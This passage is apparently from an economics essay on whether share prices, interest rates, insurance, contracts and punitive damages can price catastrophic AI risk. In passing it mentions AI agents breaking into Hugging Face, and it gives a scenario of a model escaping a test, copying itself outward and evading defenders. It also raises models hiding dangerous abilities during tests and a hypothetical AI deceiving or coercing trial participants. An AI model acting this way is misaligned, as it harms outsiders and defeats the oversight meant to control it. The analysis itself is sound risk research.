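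A high price can even be a sign of fear. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models investors who worry that a sudden leap in AI will cost them their incomes. In the main example, the leap makes the economy 50 per cent larger but leaves the typical household 25 per cent poorer, because the owners of private AI companies take most of the gain. Dividends on public AI shares more than triple at the same moment, so the shares act as insurance against losing one's job to AI. Even if the leap has only a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the price of AI shares relative to their dividends roughly doubles compared with other shares. A chance of extinction narrows the difference, since nobody would be left to collect the dividends. (AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline.)

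The share price can't show which of these explanations is right, because it depends on at least three unknowns. If r is 10 per cent, g is 5 per cent and h is 1 per cent, the formula gives a 17 per cent rise when investors perceive less danger and h falls to 0.13 per cent. It gives the same rise when better sales forecasts lift g to 5.87 per cent, or when investors are more cheerful and accept a return of 9.13 per cent.

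Later price movements might separate the explanations better, if enough of them accumulate.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Investors think the risk is small | The price falls sharply when strong new evidence of danger appears |
| They knew already | The price ignores repeated warnings but reacts to new facts |
| They expect others to bear it | The price falls when a law or ruling makes developers pay more of the harm |
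| They haven't thought about it | The price reacts to old information after the press picks it up |
| They use the shares as a hedge | The price rises on news that AI will replace more workers, even if Anthropic's own prospects are no better |

### Whether a lower price would make the company more careful

If investors took a sixth off Anthropic's value because of a 1 per cent yearly chance of ruin, the reduction would be about $250 billion at the offer price. The company would have to sell 20 per cent more shares to raise the same $81 billion, and the shares held by its founders and employees would be worth a sixth less. They would have a strong reason to reduce the risk, provided investors would notice the improvement and pay more for the shares.

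New shareholders have little direct power, though. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a special share gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, while a trust elects a majority of the directors. This arrangement can help the company prioritise safety when investors are impatient, but it can just as easily let management disregard investors who are worried about risk. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct.

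Investors may not want more caution anyway. Anthropic warned them that holding back a model for more safety testing could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). In the formula, a delay lowers C and may lower h. If the chance of ruin is 1 per cent, a delay that costs 1 per cent of all future cash flow pays for itself only if it cuts that chance to 0.94 per cent or less. Shareholders can see the lost sales within a quarter but may never be able to confirm that the risk fell.

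### Learning from incidents

Economists often use an event study to measure how investors respond to bad news. They estimate how a share usually moves with the market, then compare this with how it moved when the news broke. If a developer's shares fall by 4 per cent after an incident, on a day when the market's fall would explain 1.5 per cent, they attribute the other 2.5 per cent to the incident. Unlike a first-day price, this isolates the effect of one piece of information.

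There has been little data for applying the method to frontier AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded. By early December, Anthropic's shares had been trading for barely two weeks, and OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027. Google's shares have traded for decades, but their price also reflects its search and advertising businesses.

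Small effects would be very hard to detect even with a longer record. A 1 per cent annual chance of the $10 billion harm in the example lowers the value of a $1.5 trillion company by about 0.1 per cent. If the shares normally move by about 4 per cent a day for unrelated reasons, an economist would need roughly 6,400 incidents to distinguish an effect of that size from chance.

Investors' response is easier to see after a big disaster. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010, BP lost $105 billion of its market value, or 55 per cent, according to Tomei and colleagues. The spill eventually cost the company $65 billion in clean-up and legal settlements. Much of the damage fell on people who had never dealt with BP, so investors can price harm to strangers when they expect the company to be held liable for it. Tomei and colleagues credit investors with making BP disclose more and govern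 itself better afterwards.

But BP's share price fell after the oil had leaked. If investors had seen a 1 per cent chance each year of a loss that large before the spill, the shares should already have been about 10 per cent cheaper, which would have given BP a reason to drill more carefully. The size of the fall doesn't show whether the shares were already cheaper because of this risk. BP was also able to pay, which may not be true of an AI developer that causes a much larger disaster.

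### What interest rates show

Some economists have looked for signs of AI risk outside the shares of AI companies. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued, in an online post that became an academic paper, that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if people expect AI to transform the world soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Lenders would have to offer them more to put money aside. A simple version of the rule is:

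*real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + a × expected growth*

The number a, often about 2, measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If a is 2 and investors came to expect growth of 10 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent, the real interest rate should rise by 16 percentage points. A 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction would add 1 percentage point.

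Chow and colleagues concluded from the low 30- to 50-year real interest rates at the time that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. The argument is appealing because it doesn't depend on which companies win or whether AI turns out well. However, people may not behave as it assumes. Someone who fears the end of the world might still save, since savings are useful only if the world survives.

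In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied how yields on long-term American government bonds moved around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner. Dropping any one, two or three releases didn't remove the pattern.

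This is the opposite of what the simple theory seems to predict for good AI news. Taken at face value, the average release lowered either investors' forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means either an existential disaster or an economy so rich that money no longer matters. The second number is twice the first because Andrews and Farboodi set a at 2.

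Andrews and Farboodi call these effects large, but adding them up makes the second explanation hard to believe. If all 30 releases had a lasting effect of that size, investors would have started out estimating the yearly chance at 2.9 per cent or more, then grown steadily calmer as AI improved. There is little sign of this in the public debate of those years.

Other economists explain falling yields without appealing to fear or pessimism. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether falling yields mean that markets expect less growth. They argue that AI improves the government's finances, which makes its bonds safer, so investors accept a lower return. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI can lower interest rates while speeding up growth. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes growth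 rising from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The gains go mainly to owners of risky assets, and the households that set the price of safe bonds expect to do worse.

Andrews and Farboodi accept that their data can't settle the matter. Their results are good evidence that investors respond to AI progress, but don't reliably show how likely investors think a catastrophe is.

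They also show why comparing the prices of two assets can't reveal the chance of extinction. Suppose a government bond and an AI share would each pay $100 in ten years. If investors decide there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody will be alive to collect, both should lose 10 per cent of their value, so the ratio between their prices stays the same. An investor choosing between Anthropic's shares and a bakery's can therefore leave that chance out of the comparison.

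Interest rates would not reward a careful AI developer even if they reflected extinction risk perfectly. The risk would raise rates as much for a bakery as for Anthropic, and Anthropic could not lower its own rate by improving its safeguards.

### What business customers pay for

Customers can be more selective than the bond market because they choose between particular models. Before signing a contract, a large company might do due diligence by checking how often a model makes mistakes, whether it leaks confidential data, and whether the supplier will still exist in three years. Tomei and colleagues expect due diligence, together with buyers' standard purchasing terms, to reward developers who disclose and reduce their risks.

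Their best example is Zoom. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when millions of people started holding meetings on its software, outsiders found that its encryption was weak. Zoom hired security firms to inspect the product and introduced stronger encryption. Customers had an interest in the result because strangers might otherwise listen to their calls.

Large buyers can also set standards for a whole industry. Tomei and colleagues give the example of the American military, which has a yearly budget of $916 billion. It requires suppliers to meet one of three levels of cybersecurity and verifies that they do. A supplier that wants the contract has to meet the standard, and may then sell the same secure product to other customers. The cost of meeting such standards can keep small firms out.

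But a powerful buyer may not want a more cautious supplier. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, as Nolan recounts. Anthropic lost business because it restricted the use of its models. It warned investors that the dispute might also lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

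Ordinary customers seem to care most about how well a model works for them. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly on customers' dislike of several recent models and on problems with one model's data retention period. This is one observer's account, but none of the reasons he gives involves danger to outsiders.

### Why harm to strangers hardly counts

The travel company from the earlier example might be choosing between two models for its booking agent. Model A costs $100,000 a year, while Model B costs $115,000 and causes half as much harm. The table compares the company's total yearly cost, including any harm it has to pay for.

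| Harm expected from model A | Cost with A | Cost with B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 a year to the company itself | $140,000 | $135,000 | B |
| $400,000 a year to strangers, who recover nothing | $100,000 | $115,000 | A |
| $400,000 a year to strangers, who recover a tenth of it from the company | $140,000 | $135,000 | B |

In the second row, the company saves $15,000 by choosing model A, which does $200,000 more damage to other people than model B. Better disclosure wouldn't remove this incentive, because A would still save the company money even if it knew both figures exactly. The company might choose B anyway out of conscience or to protect its reputation, as some customers surely would.

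The third row shows that a small amount of liability can change the decision. Once strangers can recover more than 7.5 per cent of their losses from the company, model B is the cheaper choice. Disclosure is then useful because the company needs to know which model is less likely to get it sued.

Some investors want to consider harm to others even when that harm costs the investors nothing. Tomei and colleagues count 1,395 investors, with $59 trillion between them, who had endorsed the United Nations' Principles for Responsible Investment, which commit them to consider information beyond the financial accounts. If some of them refused to buy a careless developer's shares, the price might fall a little, but investors without those scruples could then buy the shares at a discount.

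### Who pays under the contract

Customers and developers can use an indemnity to shift the cost of a failure from one to the other. Tomei and colleagues describe AI suppliers offering unlimited indemnities to keep sales up. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities. In principle, an uncapped indemnity gives the developer a strong incentive to prevent failures, because the developer pays the whole loss instead of stopping at, say, a year's fees. Investors can also see from it that a bad year could be very expensive.

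The kind of loss an indemnity covers matters as much as its limit. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic's standard business terms protect customers against claims that the model's outputs or training data infringe someone's intellectual property. Customers want that promise because a publisher might sue them for using what the model wrote. Copyright claims can be costly. Anthropic settled one over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and its insurance didn't cover the full amount. But a promise to pay for copyright claims gives a developer no reason to isolate its test computers.

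ConductAtlas also describes a clause under which the customer indemnifies Anthropic against other people's claims arising from the customer's use of the service. If the travel company's agent damages a stranger's computers, the travel company may have to pay, even for the part of the claim that blames Anthropic. This could put the travel company in the third row of the table, where it has a reason to choose the safer model.

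That arrangement would be reasonable for harm the customer can prevent, for instance by limiting what its agent may do. It works less well for a flaw inside the model, which the developer can find and fix far more cheaply. The developer then loses money only if customers notice the danger and pay less or leave. A small customer may also be unable to pay a large claim, and the stranger would then have to sue the developer after all.

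None of these promises helps the logistics firm in the worm example, which never signed a contract with the developer.

### What a certificate is worth to a buyer

Most customers can't test a frontier model themselves, but a certificate can let them rely on someone else's tests. The classic example is UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on billions of products. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned buildings down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, which ought to tempt UL to be lenient. Weil thinks the system still works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it could injure, so they insist on a mark they can trust.

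AIUC, an insurance start-up, applies a similar idea to AI agents with a standard called AIUC-1. A business buying an agent can look for AIUC's certificate instead of having its own experts assess the agent. Certification should work best for failures that hurt the buyer, such as leaked data or false answers. Because AIUC's clients are also insured, someone with money at stake should eventually find out if a certificate is too generous.

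By Weil's reasoning, buyers have much less reason to want a test of whether the model might help somebody attack a third party. A developer could offer a cheaper certificate that omits that test, and most customers would lose nothing by accepting it.

Car safety ratings show that certification can protect strangers when somebody has to pay for their injuries. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, who don't choose the car and usually don't know the driver. Car insurers fund the ratings because nearly every state requires drivers to carry liability cover, and the insurers pay when their customers injure someone. A car's rating may therefore affect the buyer's insurance bill, even if the buyer doesn't care about pedestrians.

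## Why the largest losses resist pricing

Car insurers can tell whether a safer design saves them money because they handle thousands of pedestrian claims a year. No insurer has yet paid a claim for an AI catastrophe. This lack of claims data is one of six obstacles to pricing the largest AI losses, and several of the others would remain even if developers published everything they know.

### No record of losses

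Suppose an insurer sells a frontier developer a policy that pays $1 billion if one of the developer's models causes a disaster. The insurer should expect to pay an average of $10 million a year if the annual chance of a disaster is 1 in 100, but only $100,000 if it is 1 in 10,000.

It takes many years without a disaster to tell these estimates apart. To be 95 per cent sure that a developer's annual chance of a disaster is below 1 in 100, an insurer would need about 300 disaster-free company-years, or 30 years of experience with ten similar developers. To be equally sure that the chance is below 1 in 10,000, the insurer would need about 3,000 disaster-free years with the same ten developers.

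An insurer can still calculate expected claims by averaging the estimates. If it gives equal weight to 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the average chance is 0.37 per cent and expected claims are $3.7 million. The 1 in 100 estimate accounts for nine tenths of that. If a developer's test results and incident records convinced the insurer that this estimate was wrong, expected claims would fall to $550,000.

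Insurers usually charge more for a risk with a vague probability than for one with a well-established probability, even if their best guess of the odds is the same. Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and Jacqueline Meszaros described this habit in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (1993). Trout thinks it may protect insurers from the winner's curse.

Suppose the true chance of a $1 billion loss is 1 in 1,000, and three insurers estimate it at 1 in 300, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000. If each charges only its expected claims, the developer will buy from the most optimistic insurer for about $333,000, a third of the $1 million that insurer needs. Experienced insurers know that they tend to win business when they have underestimated the risk, so they add a margin to every quote.

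That margin could be large for catastrophic AI risks. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit each year, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 per cent for typical cyber cover. Trout expects that they wouldn't sell cover with a limit much above $500 million.

Disclosure would reduce this obstacle. If all three insurers could read the same detailed evidence, their estimates should move closer together, and each could safely add less. But they would still be estimating the risk of a disaster none of them had seen.

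### The cost of holding the money

An insurer that promises $1 billion needs $1 billion available. Suppose the chance of a claim is 0.1 per cent a year, and the investors who supply the money want 8 per cent a year on top of what it earns in safe bonds. Expected claims are $1 million a year and the charge for capital is $80 million, so the annual premium is $81 million before expenses.

If the developer halves its risk, expected claims fall by $0.5 million and the premium falls by 0.6 per cent, to $80.5 million.

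This result depends on the assumption that the insurer can't diversify the risk, so the whole $1 billion has to back a single policy. An insurer with other, unrelated risks can use the same capital to back several of them, because they are unlikely to produce claims in the same year. The table shows results with this assumption relaxed.

| Capital held for the policy | Premium | Premium after halving the risk | Discount |
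|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $81 million | $80.5 million | 0.6% |
| $200 million | $17 million | $16.5 million | 2.9% |
| $10 million | $1.8 million | $1.3 million | 28% |

In the last row, the insurer holds $1 billion in total to cover 100 independent policies of this size. The chance of two or more claims in a year is just under 0.5 per cent, so the insurer would meet the usual regulatory standard of surviving all but the worst year in 200. A discount of 28 per cent is large enough to influence a developer.

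Frontier AI is probably much closer to the top of the table. There are perhaps ten frontier developers, not 100, and their risks aren't independent. A large reinsurer could combine AI policies with hurricane policies, since the two risks are unrelated. But an AI disaster could also damage the reinsurer's own investments. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report for the insurance start-up AIUC, attributes about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared to AI-related companies. After an AI disaster, an insurer that owned a typical mix of American shares might have to sell them at reduced prices to pay AI claims.

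The premium in the top row is 8.1 per cent of the limit, within the range that insurers quoted to Trout. This is consistent with insurers holding nearly the full amount, but a large margin for ambiguity could produce the same figure.

Disclosure might make capital cheaper, though it can't remove the need for it. If clearer information persuaded investors to accept a return of 7.5 per cent instead of 8, the top premium would fall by $5 million, ten times what the developer would save by halving its risk. The developer would then have a much stronger incentive to disclose clearly than to reduce its risk.

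### Many claims from one failure

Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Leung and colleagues put three kinds of AI threat outside ordinary insurance, and they consider this concentration the only one of the three that poses a new problem for insurers.

Disclosure could help a single insurer a good deal, because the insurer has to know which supplier's model each client uses before it can spread its clients evenly across suppliers. Suppose its clients would claim $3 billion in total if their models failed, and each of three model suppliers has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure each year. If all the clients use one supplier, the insurer has a 1 per cent chance of losing $3 billion. If they are evenly divided among the three, it has roughly a 3 per cent chance of losing $1 billion. Expected claims are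 $30 million a year either way, but with evenly divided clients the insurer can hold $1 billion of capital instead of $3 billion, unless it also wants to be ready for two failures in the same year. If capital costs 8 per cent a year, that saves $160 million annually.

However, moving clients between insurers doesn't reduce the number of businesses that depend on each supplier. Some failures could also affect all three suppliers at once. Researchers have demonstrated "jailbreaks" (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) that work on many models, and malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another. Trout and colleagues point out that these attacks have so far only been demonstrations, and that suppliers patch their models quickly. Many software companies also keep a second supplier's model ready in case the first fails.

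Losses can become correlated without any technical failure. If an appeal court decided that developers owe damages for a kind of harm that courts had previously rejected, every insurer that covers developers would face new claims. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. Expanding liability can therefore make insurance more expensive, which complicates plans to expand both together.

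### The $100 billion scenario

Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of economic output over five years. They expect most of the loss to come from the reaction to the disaster. Insurers might withdraw cover, businesses stop adopting AI, governments restrict it, and investors sell AI shares.

Rosanes notes that the number is a scenario rather than a forecast. Trout and colleagues support it by comparing it with two scenarios from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies. One, from 2014, involves a "logic bomb", malicious code that lies hidden until something triggers it. The other, published with Lloyd's in 2015, involves a cyberattack on the American power grid. Neither scenario models losses from AI, and Trout and colleagues urge the insurance industry to build models that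 do.

Their other comparison is with the attacks of 11 September 2001. They put the total cost, including lost output, at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, a little under three times the direct loss of $56 billion from deaths and destroyed property. For $100 billion of direct AI damage to cost $3 trillion in total, the multiple would have to be 30. An economy that has invested so much in AI may well be more fragile than the economy of 2001, but that precedent doesn't support a multiple that large.

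The $100 billion alone would be hard to insure. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could provide limited cover for AI disasters costing up to about $50 billion and almost none beyond that. By Trout's count, American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of surplus capital, but they need it for hurricanes, fires and everything else they cover.

If developers and their customers disclosed who depends on which model, insurers could estimate direct damage much better, but they would learn very little about how investors and governments would react.

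### Harm larger than the company

Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. If it caused $10 trillion of harm, its shareholders would lose at most 17.5 per cent of that amount, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. Harm on that scale is conceivable. COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion of direct, health-related losses in the United States alone, according to Trout and colleagues, and several developers warn that AI could help terrorists start a pandemic.

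Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 0.1 per cent a year. Society's expected loss is then $10 billion a year, but the owners' is at most $1.75 billion. A precaution that costs the owners $3 billion a year and halves the risk would save society $5 billion a year but save the owners at most $875 million, so they would lose money by taking it.

Victims would probably recover less than 17.5 per cent. A developer's market value depends on future sales, software and staff, and much of it could vanish after a catastrophe. If the shares fell by 80 per cent, the company would be worth $350 billion, or 3.5 per cent of the harm. The prospect of such a loss gives the owners a reason to be careful, but much of the lost value would never reach the victims.

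This limit matters much less for smaller disasters than it used to. In 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, Trout thought a $20 billion bill could plausibly bankrupt the company. The same bill would be just over 1 per cent of Anthropic's value at the close of its first day of trading. Trout chose $20 billion as the most cover a single company could buy from commercial insurers. That amount is only 0.2 per cent of a $10 trillion loss.

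Trout doubts that limited assets are the main reason developers take risks. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash for accidents, because they are racing for a market they consider enormous. This is a guess about two people, but if it is right, even a developer that could pay for all the harm it did might take too little care.

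Disclosure leaves this limit unchanged.

### When the average has no limit

An insurer calculates an expected loss by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. The sum is finite only if the probability of very large losses falls quickly enough as their size increases. A "fat tail" is a set of extreme outcomes whose probability falls slowly as their size increases.

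In every row of the following table, the chance of a disaster costing more than $1 billion is 1 per cent a year. The rows differ in how quickly larger disasters become less likely. The last three columns show how much each range of disaster sizes adds to the expected yearly loss.

| If a disaster is ten times larger, it is | $1 billion to $10 billion | $10 billion to $100 billion | $100 billion to $1 trillion |
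|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times less likely | $18 million | $1.8 million | $0.18 million |
| 10 times less likely | $23 million | $23 million | $23 million |
| About 3 times less likely | $22 million | $68 million | $216 million |

In the first row, the total levels off at $20 million. In the second, it grows by another $23 million with every further range. In the third, each range adds more than the last. Pooling also fails when tails are this fat because, as Trout and colleagues explain, each new policy adds more exposure to catastrophe than its premium can support.

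The economist Martin Weitzman made a related argument about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). People have only limited data for estimating how widely future outcomes might vary, and their uncertainty about that spread makes extreme outcomes more likely than a bell curve would suggest. Weitzman also assumed that losing a dollar hurts more as people become poorer, with no upper limit as they approach having nothing. As outcomes get worse, the harm can then grow faster than its probability shrinks, so the expected loss of welfare is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost everything to reduce the danger slightly.

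Weitzman called this a "dismal theorem", though he didn't conclude that society should spend everything on the climate. He accepted that some bound on the harm would make the answer finite, but argued that nobody knows where to put the bound and that the result depends heavily on the choice.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the infinite result holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and the value of avoiding ruin rises without limit. He gave the example of an asteroid that would take $10 trillion to deflect. On Weitzman's assumptions, society should pay that however small the chance of a collision, even far below one in a trillion. Almost nobody would accept that, and people who cross a road to save a minute don't treat a tiny risk of death as infinitely bad.

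Nordhaus is right that an infinite price is useless, and the dollar losses in the table must have some limit because the world's wealth is finite. But Weitzman's narrower point still holds, because the expected loss depends heavily on where that limit is set, and nobody has ever tested it. Raising the limit from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion raises the expected loss in the table's third row from about $3 billion a year to about $10 billion.

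An insurer can avoid the problem by capping the payout. A policy that pays $1 billion after any disaster above that size has expected claims of $10 million in all three rows. The cap lets the insurer set a premium without knowing how fat the tail is, but the insurer then charges the same premium to a developer whose worst accident would cost $2 billion and to one whose worst accident could ruin a continent.

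Incident reports wouldn't show which row is correct, and they might be falsely reassuring. Trout and colleagues estimate that the number of publicly known AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew 4.5-fold a year. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80 per cent over the period, although they warn that the data are noisy. Over a similar period, the worst cases went from an invented refund policy at Air Canada to lawsuits over deaths and a solar company's claim for at least $110 million over falsehoods it says Google's AI search feature published about it. An insurer that counted only incidents would have concluded that the technology was becoming safer, and it would need data from several very large disasters to measure the risk of the largest losses.

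### Losses that nobody is left to claim

Human extinction would leave no one to file a claim, no court to hear it and no insurer to pay it. An insurer's expected payout for extinction is therefore zero, however likely extinction is. If one insurer charged for the risk anyway, a competitor could offer a lower premium by leaving the risk out, and would never lose money as a result.

This can make the more dangerous choice look cheaper. Suppose a developer has to choose between two designs. Design A has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage. Design B has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of doing the same damage and a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The expected bill is $2 billion a year for A and $1 billion for B, so a developer that looked only at its bill would choose B.

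The government can't fill the gap by promising to pay because, as Trout points out, governments are as unable as companies to compensate anyone after human extinction. The developer's owners and staff would die too, which gives them a reason to prefer design A, but they had that reason before anyone tried to price AI risk.

Disclosure does nothing to reduce this obstacle. Even if a developer published a precise and honest estimate of the chance of extinction, insurers would have no reason to include it in the premium.

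### Whether a rough price is better than none

Supporters of pricing can reply that leaving catastrophe out of the price means charging nothing for it, which is certainly wrong, and that even the crude premiums Trout defends are an improvement.

A simple example shows how accurate the price has to be. Suppose a developer is considering many projects, each of which does an average of $4 million of harm to strangers. The projects' benefits all go to the developer and range evenly from zero to $20 million. If the developer pays nothing for the harm, it launches every project, including those that do more harm than good. If it pays $4 million per project, it drops only those. If it pays $8 million, it also drops some projects that do more good than harm, and society loses exactly as much as it did when the developer paid nothing.

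A rough price therefore beats no price as long as it is less than double the true harm, but a price that is far too low does little good. A price set at a tenth of the true harm removes 19 per cent of the waste, and one set at a hundredth removes 2 per cent. An insurer that charges as if the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, when it is really 1 in 100, removes only that 2 per cent.

New catastrophe cover is more likely to be expensive. In the capital example, the premium was 81 times the expected claims, so society might be better off without it if the developer could do at most $1 billion of harm. But if the same event would do $10 trillion of harm, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, and the $81 million premium is less than 1 per cent of that. Nobody can tell whether the rough price is far too high or far too low without knowing the tail of the loss distribution. Trout's argument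 therefore justifies a modest charge, but it can't show that a particular insurer's premium is an improvement.

### Scenario models instead of loss records

Insurers sometimes estimate losses before they occur, for instance by using the physics of wind to predict hurricane damage. Trout and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI agents, using realistic tests to find out how often an agent fails and red-teaming to find out how badly.

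This should work well for ordinary mistakes. An insurer could test a refund agent on 10,000 simulated bookings and count the wrong payments, without waiting for claims.

A catastrophe requires more steps. Suppose a scenario model gives a 20 per cent chance that an AI model breaks out of a test during the year, a 10 per cent chance that it then copies itself to outside computers, a 10 per cent chance that it then evades the defenders, and a 5 per cent chance that it then does $1 billion of damage. Multiplying the four probabilities gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of the loss, or $100,000 a year in expected claims on the $1 billion policy.

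If each of the four numbers could be three times too high or too low, the estimate could range from about $1,200 to $8.1 million. The errors might partly cancel, but they could also compound, because a model clever enough to break out is probably also better at evading defenders.

Published test results could settle the first two numbers and narrow the range to between $11,000 and $900,000. The other two numbers depend on how the outside world would respond, which the developer can't test safely. Hurricane modellers face similar uncertainties, but they can soon check their models against a new season of storms and see where they went wrong.

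Trout would also ask experts to estimate catastrophic risk, and pay them in a way that rewards honesty. But an honest expert can still be mistaken, and if no disaster happens for decades, nobody will find out which experts to trust. Trout and colleagues say correlated losses are the most uncertain part of a premium. Their pricing formula includes a factor for these losses, but they give no value for it.

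### Smaller disasters with the same causes

Insurers may not need to price the worst disasters if smaller ones have the same causes. Trout's main hope for reducing extinction risk is that a developer that prevents insurable catastrophes will also make some uninsurable ones less likely.

Suppose the earlier developer, which has a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $500 million escape, also has a 0.01 per cent yearly chance that an escaped model does $10 trillion of damage, and that isolating the test computers for $2 million a year halves both risks. The insurer covers only the smaller accident, but it can offer a discount of $2.5 million a year, so the developer buys the isolation. This also reduces society's expected losses from the larger disaster by $500 million a year, without anyone having to price that risk.

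Now suppose the developer could spend the same $2 million checking whether its models hide dangerous abilities during tests. The check halves the larger risk but doesn't affect the smaller one. It is worth nearly as much to society, but the insurer gives no discount for it, and the developer doesn't buy it.

How much this answer achieves therefore depends on which dangers share causes. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face has much in common with a larger escape, because both involve weak isolation and a model that goes beyond its task, but a chatbot's false refund has nothing obvious in common with a terrorist's use of a model to design a virus. In 2024, Trout made much the same objection to Weil's plan for punitive damages, arguing that smaller harms linked to the uninsurable ones might be hard to find and that a charge on them would give developers only a vague idea of what to fix.

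If disclosed incident reports explained why each failure happened, researchers could more easily identify the weaknesses that also appear in catastrophe scenarios, and insurers could reward developers for removing them.

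## Schemes for bringing extreme losses into the price

An insurer that could never pay for a $10 trillion disaster has no reason to give a developer a discount for making one less likely. Several writers have proposed ways to charge for that risk anyway, or to raise money so that insurers can cover more of it.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's idea relies on small accidents that reveal a much larger danger. After such an accident, a court would order the developer to compensate the victims and to pay them punitive damages, an extra sum that reflects the disaster that could have happened.

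In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some fall ill. The developer can afford to compensate these patients. But it released a model that would deceive people, and it couldn't have been sure the damage would stay so small.

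Each victim's share of the punitive damages would be:

*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to pay for, estimated as of when the developer trained or released the model. CP is the victim's own compensation, and CT is the expected compensation for all victims. EP measures how closely the victim's injury is linked to the risk of those disasters. If precautions that halve the injury also halve that risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP across all the injuries.

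Suppose the model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm, N, is $1 billion. It deceives 200 patients and gives another 200 the wrong dose because of arithmetic errors, and each patient suffers $500,000 of damage. Unlike the arithmetic errors, the deceit is closely linked to the larger danger.

| | Deceived patients | Patients given the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
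| Compensation for each | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Link to the larger danger (EP) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Punitive damages for each | $4.17 million | $0.83 million |
| Punitive damages for all 200 | $833 million | $167 million |

The punitive damages add up to $1 billion, the same as N. But the developer pays them only if the trial goes wrong. If the chance of that was 10 per cent beforehand, the developer expected to pay only $100 million, a tenth of the harm it risked. The formula avoids this problem if CT is the expected compensation, which is 10 per cent of $200 million, or $20 million. The punitive damages then rise to $10 billion. Weil defines CT as expected harm, but also suggests that courts could estimate it by adding up the harm the system has actually done. That estimate would make the developer pay too little.

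Jurors would need an estimate of N. Weil suggests that expert witnesses test, for each route to catastrophe, whether the model is capable of following it and how likely it would be to do so, then add up the expected harm. The total would be a minimum, because experts can't test a route they haven't thought of. Published risk reports could help, but a phrase such as "very unlikely" would be too vague for jurors, as it is for underwriters. Lawyers could get more precise evidence through discovery.

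Weil said in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024) that jurors don't have to be right every time, because developers will still expect to pay roughly the right amount if jurors' errors aren't consistently too high or too low. Trout thinks jurors' estimates would vary so much that a developer might consider good lawyers a safer investment than good safeguards.

American courts would also have to change the law. They currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far these damages can exceed compensation. In the example, punitive damages are five times the compensation using the smaller figure and 50 times using the larger. Weil doesn't expect courts to make this change on their own, and admits that when legislatures change tort law, they nearly always do so to limit liability. A statute that gave developers advance notice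 might resolve the constitutional objection.

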